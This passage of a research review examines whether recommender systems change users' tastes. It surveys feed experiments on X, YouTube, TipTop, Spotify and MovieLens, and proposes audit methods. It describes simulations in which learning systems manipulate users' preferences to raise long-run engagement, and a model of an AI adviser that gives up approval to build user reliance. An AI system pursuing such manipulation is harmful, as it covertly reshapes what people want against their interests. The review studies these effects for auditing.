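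A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would have seen in the chronological feed and in the algorithmic feed. News organisations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one. Political activists supplied 22% and 27%, respectively, and conservative posts made up 15% and 17%.

| Final result | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
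|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities that Republicans consider important, such as immigration (average share) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Chance would rarely produce differences as large as those between the first two columns (p-values from 0.009 to 0.025), but it could easily produce those between the last two. The three groups that had recently used the algorithm resemble one another, and only the people who stayed on the chronological feed differ, which is the pattern a lasting effect would produce. However, people had chosen their original feeds rather than being randomly assigned to them, so differences between the left and right halves of the table could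 reflect who chose each feed.

Turning the algorithm on moved people 0.124 standard deviations in the conservative direction on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events. It did not detectably change which party they identified with or how warmly they felt towards each party. Turning the algorithm off also moved the index in the conservative direction, by 0.017 standard deviations. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a reversal of about 0.03 to a further conservative shift of about 0.06. That interval excludes any reversal larger than about a fifth of the effect of turning the algorithm on.

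The study clearly supports the consumption claim, since people who switched to the algorithm used X more and followed different accounts. Its support for the taste claim is weaker. Everyone answered the same questions, but while still on their assigned feeds, and someone who has read about Trump that morning may answer differently after a month away from X. The researchers also inferred that the effect lasts by comparing different people, without switching anyone to the algorithm and back again. The experiment cannot support the selection or intent claims, because it compared X's policy with a chronological list, not with the policy X would have had if opinions could not change.

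### Where the past is stored

At least three explanations fit the asymmetry. People may have changed their minds for good, as someone convinced by a book stays convinced without rereading it. Their new opinions may be fading, but too slowly to detect in seven weeks. Or they may have followed conservative accounts while the algorithm was on, and still see posts from those accounts after it is turned off.

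The confidence interval limits how fast any fading can be. Suppose long-standing users of the algorithm had also shifted by 0.124, and that the shift began to fade once the algorithm was off. If it halved every five weeks, as the payments' effect did in the phone experiment, 62% of it would have disappeared by the final survey, a reversal of 0.077, which is outside the interval. If it halved every 20 weeks, the reversal would be 0.027, at the edge of the interval. Slower fading would fit the results.

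Gauthier and colleagues emphasise the follow list. People switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, while people switched away from it kept following the same accounts. The researchers add that giving up Facebook altogether has had political effects, as in the 2018 deactivation experiment. A similar experiment during the 2020 election reduced reported votes for Trump, although the result missed the significance threshold set in advance. Unlike switching to a chronological feed, deactivation cuts people off from the accounts they follow. But it also removes the rest of the site, so this comparison is only suggestive.

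Anti-Zelensky sentiment rose by 7.4 percentage points when the algorithm was on, but the share of people following any conservative account rose by only 3.7 points. New follows therefore reached too few people to sustain the whole shift, unless many people who already followed such accounts added more of them.

| Reading | A year after the algorithm goes off | If researchers also restore the old follow list |
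|---|---|---|
| Changed opinion | The new opinion remains | It still remains |
| Slow decay | The new opinion has faded | It fades with or without the old list |
| Past stored in the follow list | The new opinion remains while she follows the same accounts | It fades |

An experimenter could separate the readings by turning the algorithm on for some chronological users, turning it off again, and restoring the original follow lists of a random half. Surveys over the following year would provide the data for the table. The answer matters for an audit because if the algorithm's past effect persists through the follow list, it is part of the user's exposure. Restoring the list would remove that effect at once, whereas a changed opinion would stay with the user even if she left X.

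The asymmetry may also come from differences between the two groups of users. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and more often college-educated. Adjusting for such traits did not alter the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could affect both the choice of feed and the response to a new one. Since the algorithmic feed is the default, some chronological users had probably used it before, so for them the experiment measured a return to the algorithm rather than a first encounter.

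### Why switching off can find nothing

Suppose 30% of people hold some opinion when they join a platform, and the platform's algorithm permanently raises this to 36% within weeks. Years later, researchers switch the algorithm off for a random half of users and find that 36% of each half hold the opinion. They correctly estimate that switching it off now has no effect. But they cannot recover the original six-percentage-point effect from this experiment, because everyone in it has already been exposed to the algorithm.

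The best-known null result comes from replacing algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. Academics working with Meta did this for some Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Switching the algorithm off on X gave the same null result, even though switching it on during the same weeks had an effect. The Meta result is therefore compatible with Facebook's algorithm having influenced opinion before the experiment, but equally compatible with it never having done so.

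Kalra adds that participants in the Meta experiments had to opt in, so they knew they were being studied and may have differed from other users. She also objects to using the chronological feed as a comparison, because its content depends on which accounts users follow.

Changing an algorithmic feed can still affect people who have long used one. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers used a browser extension to rearrange X's algorithmic feed. Moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down changed how participants felt about the opposing party. A targeted change like this may have a larger effect than replacing the whole feed, which makes many changes whose effects could offset each other.

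### A short session on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants watched a first video, then chose each following one from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. For a random half of participants, two recommendations took the same side as the last video and two took the other side. For the rest, three took the same side and one took the other. The researchers drew both sets from YouTube's own recommendations, but YouTube's system did not adapt to the participants. In total, 8,883 people took part in the three experiments with this design and a fourth experiment.

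The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Among conservatives, the liberal share of chosen videos fell by 12 percentage points, about as much as it would have if everyone had picked at random. Among liberals, that share rose by 6 points. These figures support the claim about consumption but provide very little evidence about taste.

The slant had little effect on opinions. Liu and colleagues scored each person's policy views from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), a week before the session and straight after it. In most groups, they detected no effect. The exceptions came from one minimum-wage experiment, where the slant shifted views in the conservative direction, by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. In the fourth experiment, participants watched fixed sequences that either grew more extreme or stayed constant,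 and they again found little effect on opinion.

The method could detect persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned moderates a liberal or a conservative first video, and the assignment affected their opinions by two or three times the smallest effect of slanted recommendations that the study could reliably detect. A single required video apparently affected opinions more than a modest slant in the videos people could choose from.

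The average session lasted 23 minutes, so the experiment did not test the effects of months of use. Liu and colleagues defend the length by noting that the median exposure in comparable persuasion experiments was 101 seconds. That comparison is a good reason to expect some effect if a slanted feed persuades people quickly, but it does not justify using such short sessions to study the habit stock, which takes many repetitions to build, or a recommender that gains from small changes accumulated over a year.

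In a longer-exposure experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, nudges towards balanced news made people's viewing more balanced but did not detectably change their attitudes. Another study used automated accounts that started from real users' viewing histories. When an account with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting that history. Past interests may therefore fade faster from YouTube's recommendations than from a follow list on X, though people who watch extreme channels on YouTube also tend to subscribe to them.

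### A random feed where follow lists hardly matter

Kalra's experiment in India partly tests the follow-list interpretation. The platform, which she calls TipTop to protect its identity, shows most users a feed of trending posts, and they rarely follow one another. Treated users received a random feed from February 2023 to the end of the year. Kalra analysed the first month of behaviour for 231,814 active Hindi-language users, focusing on "toxic" posts, which Google's Perspective software scored as likely to drive people out of a discussion.

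| Over one month | All users | Fifth with the most toxic past feeds | Fifth with the least toxic past feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed with the personalised feed | 19 | 38 | 10 |
| Effect of the random feed on toxic posts viewed | −27% | −49% | About 3 more |
| Effect of the random feed on toxic posts shared | −20% | −34% | No increase |

These results support the consumption claim on a very large scale. Roughly half of the 27% drop came from people leaving or losing interest, as the average user viewed 14% fewer posts of any kind. *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (Kalra, 2026), a later summary of the experiment, attributes the drop mainly to lower use among people with a stronger interest in toxic posts.

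Users also became 18% more likely to share a toxic post they viewed once they saw fewer of them. Kalra concludes that people seek out what they already like and that their behaviour is hard to change. But the two groups were choosing from different sets of posts. For example, a user who likes to forward one political insult a day to her friends would share 20% of them if she saw five and 50% if she saw two, although her taste is the same. The random posts may also have been easier to share than the personalised ones.

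Kalra's model has a related limit. It assumes that each person's taste is fixed and that the feed influences her only through what she thinks her social group finds acceptable. Under these assumptions, the model implies that cutting the toxic share of a feed by 1% lowers the toxic share of what people pass on by only 0.16%. The estimate is useful for predicting how sharing responds to moderation, but it is not evidence that tastes are fixed, because the model assumes they are.

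The attitude survey is more informative about lasting effects. After the random feed had ended, Kalra's team surveyed more than 8,000 participants and found no difference in political attitudes, precisely enough to rule out gaps of 5 percentage points. If only follow lists kept opinions from reverting, opinions on TipTop should have changed, since follow lists there store so little. Perhaps they didn't because the algorithm had never shifted them, because any shift was permanent, or because people found similar posts elsewhere. Treated users with the most toxic past feeds did report spending more time on other platforms. The survey could also have missed an effect as small as the 4.7-point change in policy priorities on X.

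In a six-week experiment reported in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Those users then spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer adverts. A system that maximises engagement may therefore show toxic posts even if nobody's taste changes, so finding many such posts in a feed is poor evidence of engineered preference change.

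### Podcasts after the experiment ended

A Spotify experiment comes closest to testing users later under equal exposure. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) studied 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the app. For two weeks in spring 2019, a shelf near the top of the home screen showed each of them ten podcasts. One group saw podcasts chosen based on the music they listened to, and the other saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same age, gender and country. Spotify did not update the recommendations during the experiment, so they could not adapt to what people played.

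The personalised shelf raised podcast plays by 28.9%. Among people who played any podcast, it also lowered a standard measure of the variety of categories they listened to by 11.5%. Plays rose by about 10% in parts of the app that the experiment had not changed, such as search and the user's own library. Holtz and colleagues suggest that personalised recommendations may therefore affect preferences. A simpler explanation is that people found a show on the home screen and went back to it by another route.

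The researchers followed both groups until 17 July, eleven weeks after the experiment. During that time, the home screen showed the two groups almost the same number of podcast recommendations. The differences in plays and variety shrank quickly, and in some cases vanished, both on the home screen and elsewhere. In an appendix, Holtz and colleagues conclude that brief exposure did not change what people later looked for on their own. This conclusion undercuts the suggestion about preferences in their main text.

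The comparison is cleanest for the first few weeks, because Spotify gave everyone the personalised shelf in late May and the original control group could then catch up. Both groups received the same number of recommendations, but the shows recommended may have differed.

The increase in listening was also small. Users of the popular shelf played an average of only 0.077 podcasts each, so a 28.9% increase amounts to one extra play for every 45 people. Few listeners could have built up much habit stock from that. The result is good evidence that the effect of briefly promoting something new can fade fast, but weak evidence about someone who has spent a year listening to what a feed selected.

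Spotify's results also differ from X's. The personalised shelf raised the number of podcasts people followed by 51%, so their follow lists, like those on X, preserved some of the effect of past recommendations, yet their listening returned to normal. Spotify listeners have to choose to open a podcast they follow, whereas posts from accounts that users follow on X appear in their feeds automatically. Changes to a follow list may matter more when they keep bringing users content without any effort on their part.

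### Film recommendations and shown ratings

Aridor and colleagues randomised films rather than users in their experiment on MovieLens. This design is excellent for testing whether recommendations change what people watch, because each of the more than 1,000 users serves as their own comparison. It reveals less about whether recommendations change taste, because every user received them and there was no group to show what preferences would have been after six months without them.

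The experiment does show one way taste could start to drift. After people watched a film, their beliefs about similar films also changed. Aridor and colleagues point out that this creates a feedback loop on the user's side: a recommendation leads her to watch a film, which makes her surer about similar films and then more likely to watch them. They found no such change in beliefs about similar films from a recommendation alone. The loop arose on a non-commercial site, so it can occur without a firm that profits from it.

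The predicted ratings that such sites display can distort the measurements through *anchoring*, the tendency for a number people have just seen to pull their own estimates towards it. *Economic Recommender Systems* (2023), a review, lists three papers on anchoring effects by Adomavicius, Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang, beginning with *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* in 2013. Their later work also covers what people will pay and "preference pollution", the contamination of the ratings a recommender learns from.

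A viewer who would otherwise give a film three stars might give it three and a half because the site predicted four and a half. The system records the higher rating and recommends more films like that one. Her feed and her measured opinion have changed, but she might still pick the same film as before from a shelf without ratings. Unless anchoring also changes such choices, it doesn't support the claim that recommenders change people's taste.

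Anchoring is hard to tell from learning when people have not yet seen a film, because a sensible person would also move her expectations towards a reliable prediction. An experimenter could show randomly altered ratings to people who have just watched the film. They already know how much they enjoyed it, so a shift towards the number on the screen would be hard to explain as learning about its quality. The common test feed should leave out predicted ratings, or the groups may respond to the numbers instead of the videos.

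### Gaps in the evidence

| Experiment | Claim it best supports | Was exposure equal when researchers measured taste? | Was there a later test? | Did researchers vary the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Gauthier and colleagues | Consumption, with some evidence on opinion | No. The questions were the same but the feeds still differed | No | No |
| Copy of YouTube, Liu and colleagues | Consumption | Not for video choices. Opinions came from a survey after the session | No | No |
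| TipTop, Kalra | Consumption | Not for sharing | Attitudes only | No |
| Spotify, Holtz and colleagues | Consumption | Nearly, but only after the experiment | Yes, for eleven weeks | No |
| MovieLens, Aridor and colleagues | Consumption, with evidence on beliefs | No. The site recommended some films and held others back | No | No |

No experiment has a positive entry in the last column. Replacing an algorithm with a chronological or random feed removes its objective, its predictions and much of its appeal all at once, so the comparison cannot show what the same system would have done if its objective had counted only the next response. On Spotify, both shelves had the same objective, getting people to play podcasts. The column for equal exposure has no positive entry either, though one experiment came close after two weeks of light use. None of the five experiments gave its groups a common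 test feed.

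## Testing whether the system was optimised to change tastes

To test the selection claim, an auditor needs to compare versions of a recommender that differ only in their objective. Engineers have run such comparisons on live systems but measured engagement, not taste. So far, the evidence on taste comes from simulations.

### How a system can learn to change tastes

Training for long-run engagement can produce a policy that changes users' tastes without anyone asking for it. If celebrity fans watch for longer than other people, training will keep an adjustment that turns some users into fans, just as it keeps one that predicts users' interests better, because both increase viewing time.

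This can happen even if the system's own training ignores the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated it with two "unit tests", problems so small that a learner will exploit any opportunity it can detect. In one, a learner chooses each round to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. A learner that maximises only the current round's reward should defect, and ordinary learners did.

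The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better over time and so multiplied. In large populations, cooperation often became dominant, even though each copy's own training counted only the present round. A firm's retention tests could have the same effect.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a feed that makes 30 recommendations to each user from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user starts by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the rest. Seeing right-wing articles makes her more likely to click on left-wing ones. A standard algorithm, rewarded for clicks over the whole sequence, learned to spend roughly the first quarter of it testing which side a user was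 on. It then showed left-wing users mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and spent the second half showing them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more.

Retraining consistently produced this strategy. Yet a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third and then recommended only the source with the most clicks, earned similar rewards. In that simulation, a firm could have avoided changing its users' tastes with little loss of reward.

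Carroll and colleagues measured how far such a policy can depart from what users originally wanted. The table shows total scores for their simulated users, including scores from the penalised training described earlier.

| Training | Engagement | Value of the chosen items under initial tastes | Value under the tastes a random feed would have produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
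| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalties | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, from items that the users would originally have found worthless on average.

All three teams built the incentive into their simulated worlds. Carroll and colleagues made users' choices more predictable for certain tastes, so that the system would gain by moving people toward them, and they warn that real settings may not have this property. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing a topic always increased interest in it. The simulations therefore show that common training methods can find and exploit an effect on taste where one exists. An auditor can't learn from them whether a particular platform would benefit from changing its users' tastes.

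### What deployed recommenders count

*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that large recommenders commonly rank items by the user's predicted immediate response. It says reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to maximise total reward over time, is rarely used live at that scale. X, as noted earlier, also ranks posts by predicted engagement.

Some newer systems are optimised for outcomes further in the future. Ben Ayed and colleagues, who work at Pinterest, trained a policy to maximise engagement until the user leaves. In a live test on a video platform, it increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), also from Pinterest, describes a system that used predictions of whether people would return to items they had saved. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited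 items rose by 0.95–1.42%.

*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Kuaishou that was rewarded each time a user clicked on an author's video, watched it properly, followed the author or sent a gift. The training counts these rewards over the whole relationship between user and author, and the stated aim is to strengthen their "mutual stickiness". The reward would rise if the system made a user fonder of an author, but also if it found authors she already likes or got her to follow someone whose videos then keep appearing.

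*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) gives auditors the closest live comparison. The researchers tested two models on Pinterest's search, related items and notifications. The control group's model predicted only immediate engagement, while the other group's also predicted "downstream rewards", such as saving further items later in the session. For notifications, the second model raised the number of weekly users by about 0.11%. The researchers did not measure what either group would have chosen if shown the same options.

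For one of Pinterest's rewards, the engineers gave double weight in training to cases in which a user engaged with an item unlike anything in her established interests. They explain that retention depends partly on helping people find new uses for the site. The share of weekly users with at least two such uses rose by 0.18%. This is good evidence that a firm has rewarded a recommender for broadening what people engage with, but weak evidence that tastes changed, because someone who saves her first picture of a garden may have loved gardens for years.

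Pinterest's method also has the two levels of Krueger and colleagues' tests. Its training data match each recommendation only with what the user did later that day. But engineers choose the weight of each reward outside the model, looking for values that improve retention while keeping immediate engagement steady. Effects that take weeks can therefore influence the policy through the choice of weights.

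| System | How far ahead training counts | Would a taste that takes weeks to build raise the score? |
|---|---|---|
| X | The next response to a post | Not in the score itself |
| RecoMind | The end of the session | No |
| Pinterest, saved items | Up to seven days | Only what appears within the week |
| Pinterest, downstream rewards | The end of the day | Only through the engineers' choice of weights |
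| Kuaishou, users and authors | The whole relationship | Yes |

### Looking for early sacrifices

The economics of habit-forming goods suggests a way to detect engineering from a system's behaviour. Triviza (2024), in *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods*, studies a seller whose customers don't foresee that using a product will make them want more of it. The most profitable contract charges a fixed fee, prices the first units below cost and prices later units above cost, so the seller gives up profit early to earn more later. If customers foresee the habit, the seller prices every unit at cost and takes its profit through the fee.

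A free feed has no price to cut, but it can show an item that gets less engagement now and more in later weeks. Testing for such choices is an idea inferred from pricing theory, not an established audit method. Suppose item X gets 1.0 minute of viewing now. Item Y gets 0.8 minutes now and, by building a taste, 0.05 minutes more in each of the next ten weeks. With a *discount factor* of 0.9, training weights each week's viewing at 0.9 times the previous week's.

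| Weekly discount factor | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 + 0.29 = 1.09 | Y |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 + 0.11 = 0.91 | X |

The system's choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.82, and it can also change with the number of weeks that training counts. At a discount factor of 0.9, Y is worth 0.98 if training counts five later weeks, so the system picks X. If training counts six, Y is worth 1.01 and the system picks Y.

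Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, finds a similar threshold for an AI system that only gives advice and whose user relies on it more as she follows that advice. In a worked example, the policy with the highest reward gives up some approval to build reliance in sixteen-round conversations, but never in fifteen-round ones. Oberman leaves changes in what the user wants to future work, but the result still suggests that an auditor should record the exact horizon, because a modest extension could make it worthwhile to sacrifice approval early on.

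To measure a sacrifice, the auditor needs the system's predictions of immediate engagement for the items it considered. The sacrifice is the highest prediction minus the prediction for the item the system showed. When the system shows Y instead of X, the sacrifice is 0.2 minutes. If the system scores immediate and later rewards separately, as Pinterest's mostly does, the auditor can set the weights on later rewards to zero and see which recommendations change. This test would miss Pinterest's reward for new interests, which has no score of its own because the engineers added it by reweighting the training data.

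The auditor then has to find out what the sacrifices achieve, which can be tested by randomly replacing some recommendations of item Y with X. If users who receive more of Y later pick similar items more often on the common test feed, the sacrifices have changed their tastes. If not, the sacrifices may have achieved something else, such as longer sessions.

Pinterest's engineers choose weights that keep total immediate engagement steady, so an average could hide losses on some recommendations that are offset by gains on others. The auditor should therefore examine individual recommendations.

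### Telling sacrifice from exploration

A system also gives up engagement when it explores, which means showing an item partly to find out whether the user likes it. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that she likes item Z and would watch it for 1.2 minutes each week. Otherwise, she would watch it for two thirds of a minute. On average, she watches Z for 0.8 minutes the first time. If she likes it, the system keeps showing it and gains 0.2 minutes a week over X, and if not, the system goes back to X. The average gain is a quarter of 0.2, or 0.05 minutes a week.

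Z therefore has the same average payoffs as Y, although her taste never changes. An auditor who saw only the early loss and later gain could not tell Z from Y. The bedtime campaign raises this problem in practice, because Luo and colleagues think it mainly revealed tastes that users already had.

The difference appears once the system has enough data to predict her response. If she dislikes Z, the system has no reason to test it on her, and if she is a fan, recommending Z involves no short-term loss because it is already the best choice. Recommending Y is still worth a short-term loss as long as her taste for it can grow. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the system made recommendations with short-term losses mainly after it had worked out which side the user was on.

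An auditor could test this with new users as follows.

1. Show every user the same 50 randomly chosen videos.
2. Give the system the responses of a random half of users, and withhold the responses of the other half.
3. Compare the engagement that the system later gives up in each half.

Both halves have had the same exposure, so their tastes should start out alike. If the sacrifices are exploration, they should be smaller in the half whose responses the system received. If they are meant to build tastes, they should continue in that half and might even begin sooner.

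A decline in sacrifices over time does not prove that the system was exploring, because a feed that had finished building a taste would also stop making sacrifices for it. In Oberman's model, when reliance doesn't fade, the adviser makes its sacrifices at the start and then stops. The auditor therefore has to look at well-understood users whose taste for the category is still weak.

The test can also fail in the other direction. New videos arrive every day and users' interests drift, so exploration never ends completely. Showing a new video to a familiar user may help the system learn about the video and serve other people better. Restricting the comparison to videos with many plays reduces this problem, but does not help when the system is checking whether a user's old interest has returned.

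A system may also sacrifice immediate engagement to keep users from getting bored, rather than to change their tastes. *Customized Dynamic Pricing When Customers Develop a Habit or Satiation* extends the pricing problem to customers whose past consumption may leave them wanting less. Similarly, a feed might hold back a user's favourite series today so that she still enjoys it next week. The later gain would then come from the series it held back, whereas a policy that builds a taste gains from the kind of item it showed.

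A system that makes no sacrifice may still have been optimised to change tastes. If Y earned 1.0 minute now, as X does, a long-horizon system would still recommend Y for the later gain, but it would give up nothing now. Prediction errors can also mislead the auditor. If the model underestimates how much people enjoy Y now, an ordinary recommendation will look like a sacrifice. Random placements let the auditor check the predictions against what users watch.

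### A fourth group with a short horizon

Changing the system's objective gives stronger evidence than inferring it from behaviour. In the earlier twelve-week experiment, the live group picked celebrity videos 16% of the time on the common test feed, and the frozen group 13%. Suppose researchers add a fourth group that uses the live group's model, retrained to count only the next response, with the same catalogue, inputs and update frequency. Suppose also that its users pick celebrity videos 13.5% of the time.

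The live policy's longer horizon therefore accounts for 2.5 of the 3 points of taste change attributed to adaptation. Detecting a 2.5-point gap takes about 2,900 users per group if each makes one test choice. Detecting the remaining half point would take about 71,000 per group, so a smaller study could not establish that the short-horizon feed changed tastes more than the frozen one did.

The frozen policy was itself trained with the long horizon, so the 2.5 points are all part of the 3 only if that training had no effect on the policy before the freeze. Suppose a frozen short-horizon policy would have scored 12.5%. Half a point of the long horizon's effect would then come from the initial policy and 2 points from what the system learned afterwards. Separating the two would require a fifth group with a frozen short-horizon policy, but the total of 2.5 would still be correct.

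This result shows that the objective's horizon caused some of the change in taste, but it doesn't quite establish the selection claim. A longer horizon also rewards exploration, variety and anything else that brings people back. The system might show celebrity videos because they lead to longer sessions, with the change in taste as a side effect. Users in the live group may also have spent more time on the app and seen more videos of every kind.

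Researchers have to avoid indirectly optimising the fourth group's system over a long horizon. If they choose its weights by looking at retention, they recreate the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' tests. If they train its model on old logs from the live feed, its initial predictions will be based on users whose tastes that feed has already changed. They should train it on data from users who have had a short-horizon or random feed, and start everyone in the experiment with similar histories.

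### Why short-horizon systems still change tastes

Suppose a user plays 51% of the celebrity videos she is shown and 50% of the dramas. A system that optimises only for her next response shows her celebrity videos, and repetition makes her fonder of them. This change in her tastes is a side effect, but Carroll and colleagues' simulation suggests that such effects can still be large, since its short-horizon system scored low when judged by users' initial tastes.

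A system set to a short horizon can also still act as if future rewards mattered. Krueger and colleagues set one learning algorithm to ignore all future rewards and used no outer loop, yet in three of five runs it cooperated about 80–90% of the time. The algorithm tended to repeat its last action, so it usually cooperated just after cooperating, when rewards were higher. It then credited those rewards to the present action instead of the previous one. A recommender could make a similar mistake. After a user had watched celebrity videos for weeks, it could record a strong response to the next one and credit that video with an appeal that the earlier ones had built.

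The researchers tried to prevent such behaviour by rotating the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from a change it had caused. This largely worked in the unit tests but not in the simulated news service. Rotating models between groups of users may therefore be worth trying, but an auditor should not accept it as proof that a feed has no incentive to change tastes.

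### Removing the path through taste

Testing the selection claim requires a system that keeps its long horizon but has no incentive to change tastes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes a way to train such a system. The method applies to "delicate" states, such as political beliefs, which are easy to manipulate and for which good outcomes are hard to specify. The designer removes the system's incentive to control these states rather than trying to specify good outcomes for them.

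For a feed, engineers could reward predicted clicks, as Everitt and colleagues suggest, but base the predictions on the tastes a user would have developed under a reference feed. This requires a model that separates the user's taste from her mood, her knowledge of the catalogue and the accounts she follows. The model also has to predict how her taste would have changed anyway. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if the model holds her taste fixed, the feed will serve her badly when she becomes interested in politics for her own reasons.

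Engineers can't build such a model from ordinary logs because, as the urn example showed, the logs may not distinguish fixed tastes from an effect of past choices. To estimate how much recommendations change taste, they would need to randomly vary what people see and then have everyone choose from the same test feed.

Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a designer has to estimate users' tastes. They trained a penalised policy on a user model learned from simulated histories, and the policy avoided most of the damage. But the learned model overestimated the unpenalised long-horizon policy's value under users' initial tastes, at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. It still ranked the policies correctly, so an auditor could use such a model to decide what to investigate, but should not rely on it to measure the harm.

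With a suitable model, the auditor can retrain the system with and without the path through taste, give both versions the same user histories, and compare their recommendations. Training involves random steps, so the recommendations will differ somewhat by chance. If two identically trained versions disagree about the top video for 8% of users, a 9% disagreement between the versions with and without the path means little. The auditor therefore needs several runs of each. In their news simulation, Krueger and colleagues used 20 runs with the outer loop and 20 without, with matching random seeds.

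Removing the path still leaves side effects, so *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* treats a system without the incentive as safe only if the delicate state is stable enough to withstand unplanned influence.

### Design documents and launch decisions

Documents can show which rewards the engineers chose, how far ahead they counted those rewards and why the firm preferred one version to another, all of which a behavioural test has to infer. Li and colleagues' account of strengthening ties between users and authors is direct evidence of an objective. It doesn't show that those ties changed anyone's taste, or that training would have produced a different policy if the ties had left tastes unchanged.

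Launch records matter most when the model itself has a short horizon, because a company can still choose between versions by their effect on retention, even if no model predicts it. Pinterest, for example, first penalised recommendations that people opened and left within a second. Engagement on the home feed improved, but measuring for longer showed that less active users were becoming less engaged and less likely to return. Pinterest then cut the limit to half a second for those users, and the trends became positive.

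An auditor should ask for the rejected versions as well as the launched ones. If the firm repeatedly chose between versions with similar immediate engagement, and the launched versions changed tastes more when tested on the same feed, its launch process may have selected for that effect. The launched versions could also have been better in some other way that happened to change tastes. Notes from the launch meetings might show which explanation the staff believed.

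Published ranking code, even with its weights, doesn't show which alternatives the firm tested or what result led it to choose those weights. When X released its ranking code, Elon Musk promised new versions every four weeks with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land. Such notes can help an auditor date a change in the feed.

Public statements mainly help identify the measures a firm cares about. TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* (2026) reports that Meta told investors its latest update to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos, had increased Instagram sessions by 0.15%. Better matching, stronger habits or changed tastes could each increase sessions. An auditor therefore has reason to ask whether Meta chose the update for its effect on sessions, and what caused the increase.

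Evidence that a firm built an addictive product is also different from evidence that it changed users' tastes. Scientific American's *Do you think these social media apps are addictive?* notes that in 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for operating apps that were addictive and harmful to young people. An app can encourage compulsive use through notifications or autoplay without changing which videos a person would pick from a given set. A firm could also deliberately widen its users' interests without making anyone use the app compulsively. A document about increasing time on the app is therefore not enough to show that the firm intended to change tastes.

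## What auditors can obtain and what the law asks them to show

The company that runs a recommender holds most of the evidence about it. An outsider's access therefore limits which claims an audit can test.

| Access | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | How the feed responds to a chosen pattern of behaviour | Any effect on users |
| Data that users donate | What real people saw and chose | Whether the feed or the user changed first, and how people who don't donate behave |
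| Platform logs with scores and random placements | Whether a group's response to unmatched items has changed | What the same people would have chosen after a different feed |
| Experiments run with the platform | How much a policy changes taste against a chosen baseline | Why the firm has that policy, unless the experiment varies the objective |
| Training objectives, with the ability to retrain | Whether the policy would differ if tastes could not respond | What people at the firm wanted |

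An auditor who can retrain the system but cannot test users may learn that the system benefits from changing users' tastes, but not whether any tastes changed. Evidence of intent has to come from internal documents.

People can donate data by exporting their own history or installing a browser extension, as some participants in the X experiment did. Those who agree to share may be unusual, though. An export that lists only what someone watched leaves out what they skipped, so the auditor can't calculate a conversion rate. Donated data become much more useful if the auditor randomises something, such as which half of the donors are paid to switch feeds.

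### What a test account can measure

*AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes software that operates TikTok on a phone and tries to steer the feed towards a chosen kind of video. It reads each video's description, transcribes the audio and gives the text two scores from 0 to 1, one for how well it fits a topic and one for how negative it is. In the full design, the software learns by trial and error whether to skip, watch, like, bookmark or repost. Each action earns a reward of 1 − distance/√2, where distance is the gap between the next video's scores and the target scores, and √2 is the largest possible gap.

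Learning this way takes thousands of videos, and TikTok's bot detection interfered, so the researchers used a simpler rule. Each account liked videos that matched the target and skipped the rest. It continued for at least 100 videos and until it had liked four of the last ten, then skipped 50 more. A control account skipped 200 videos without liking any.

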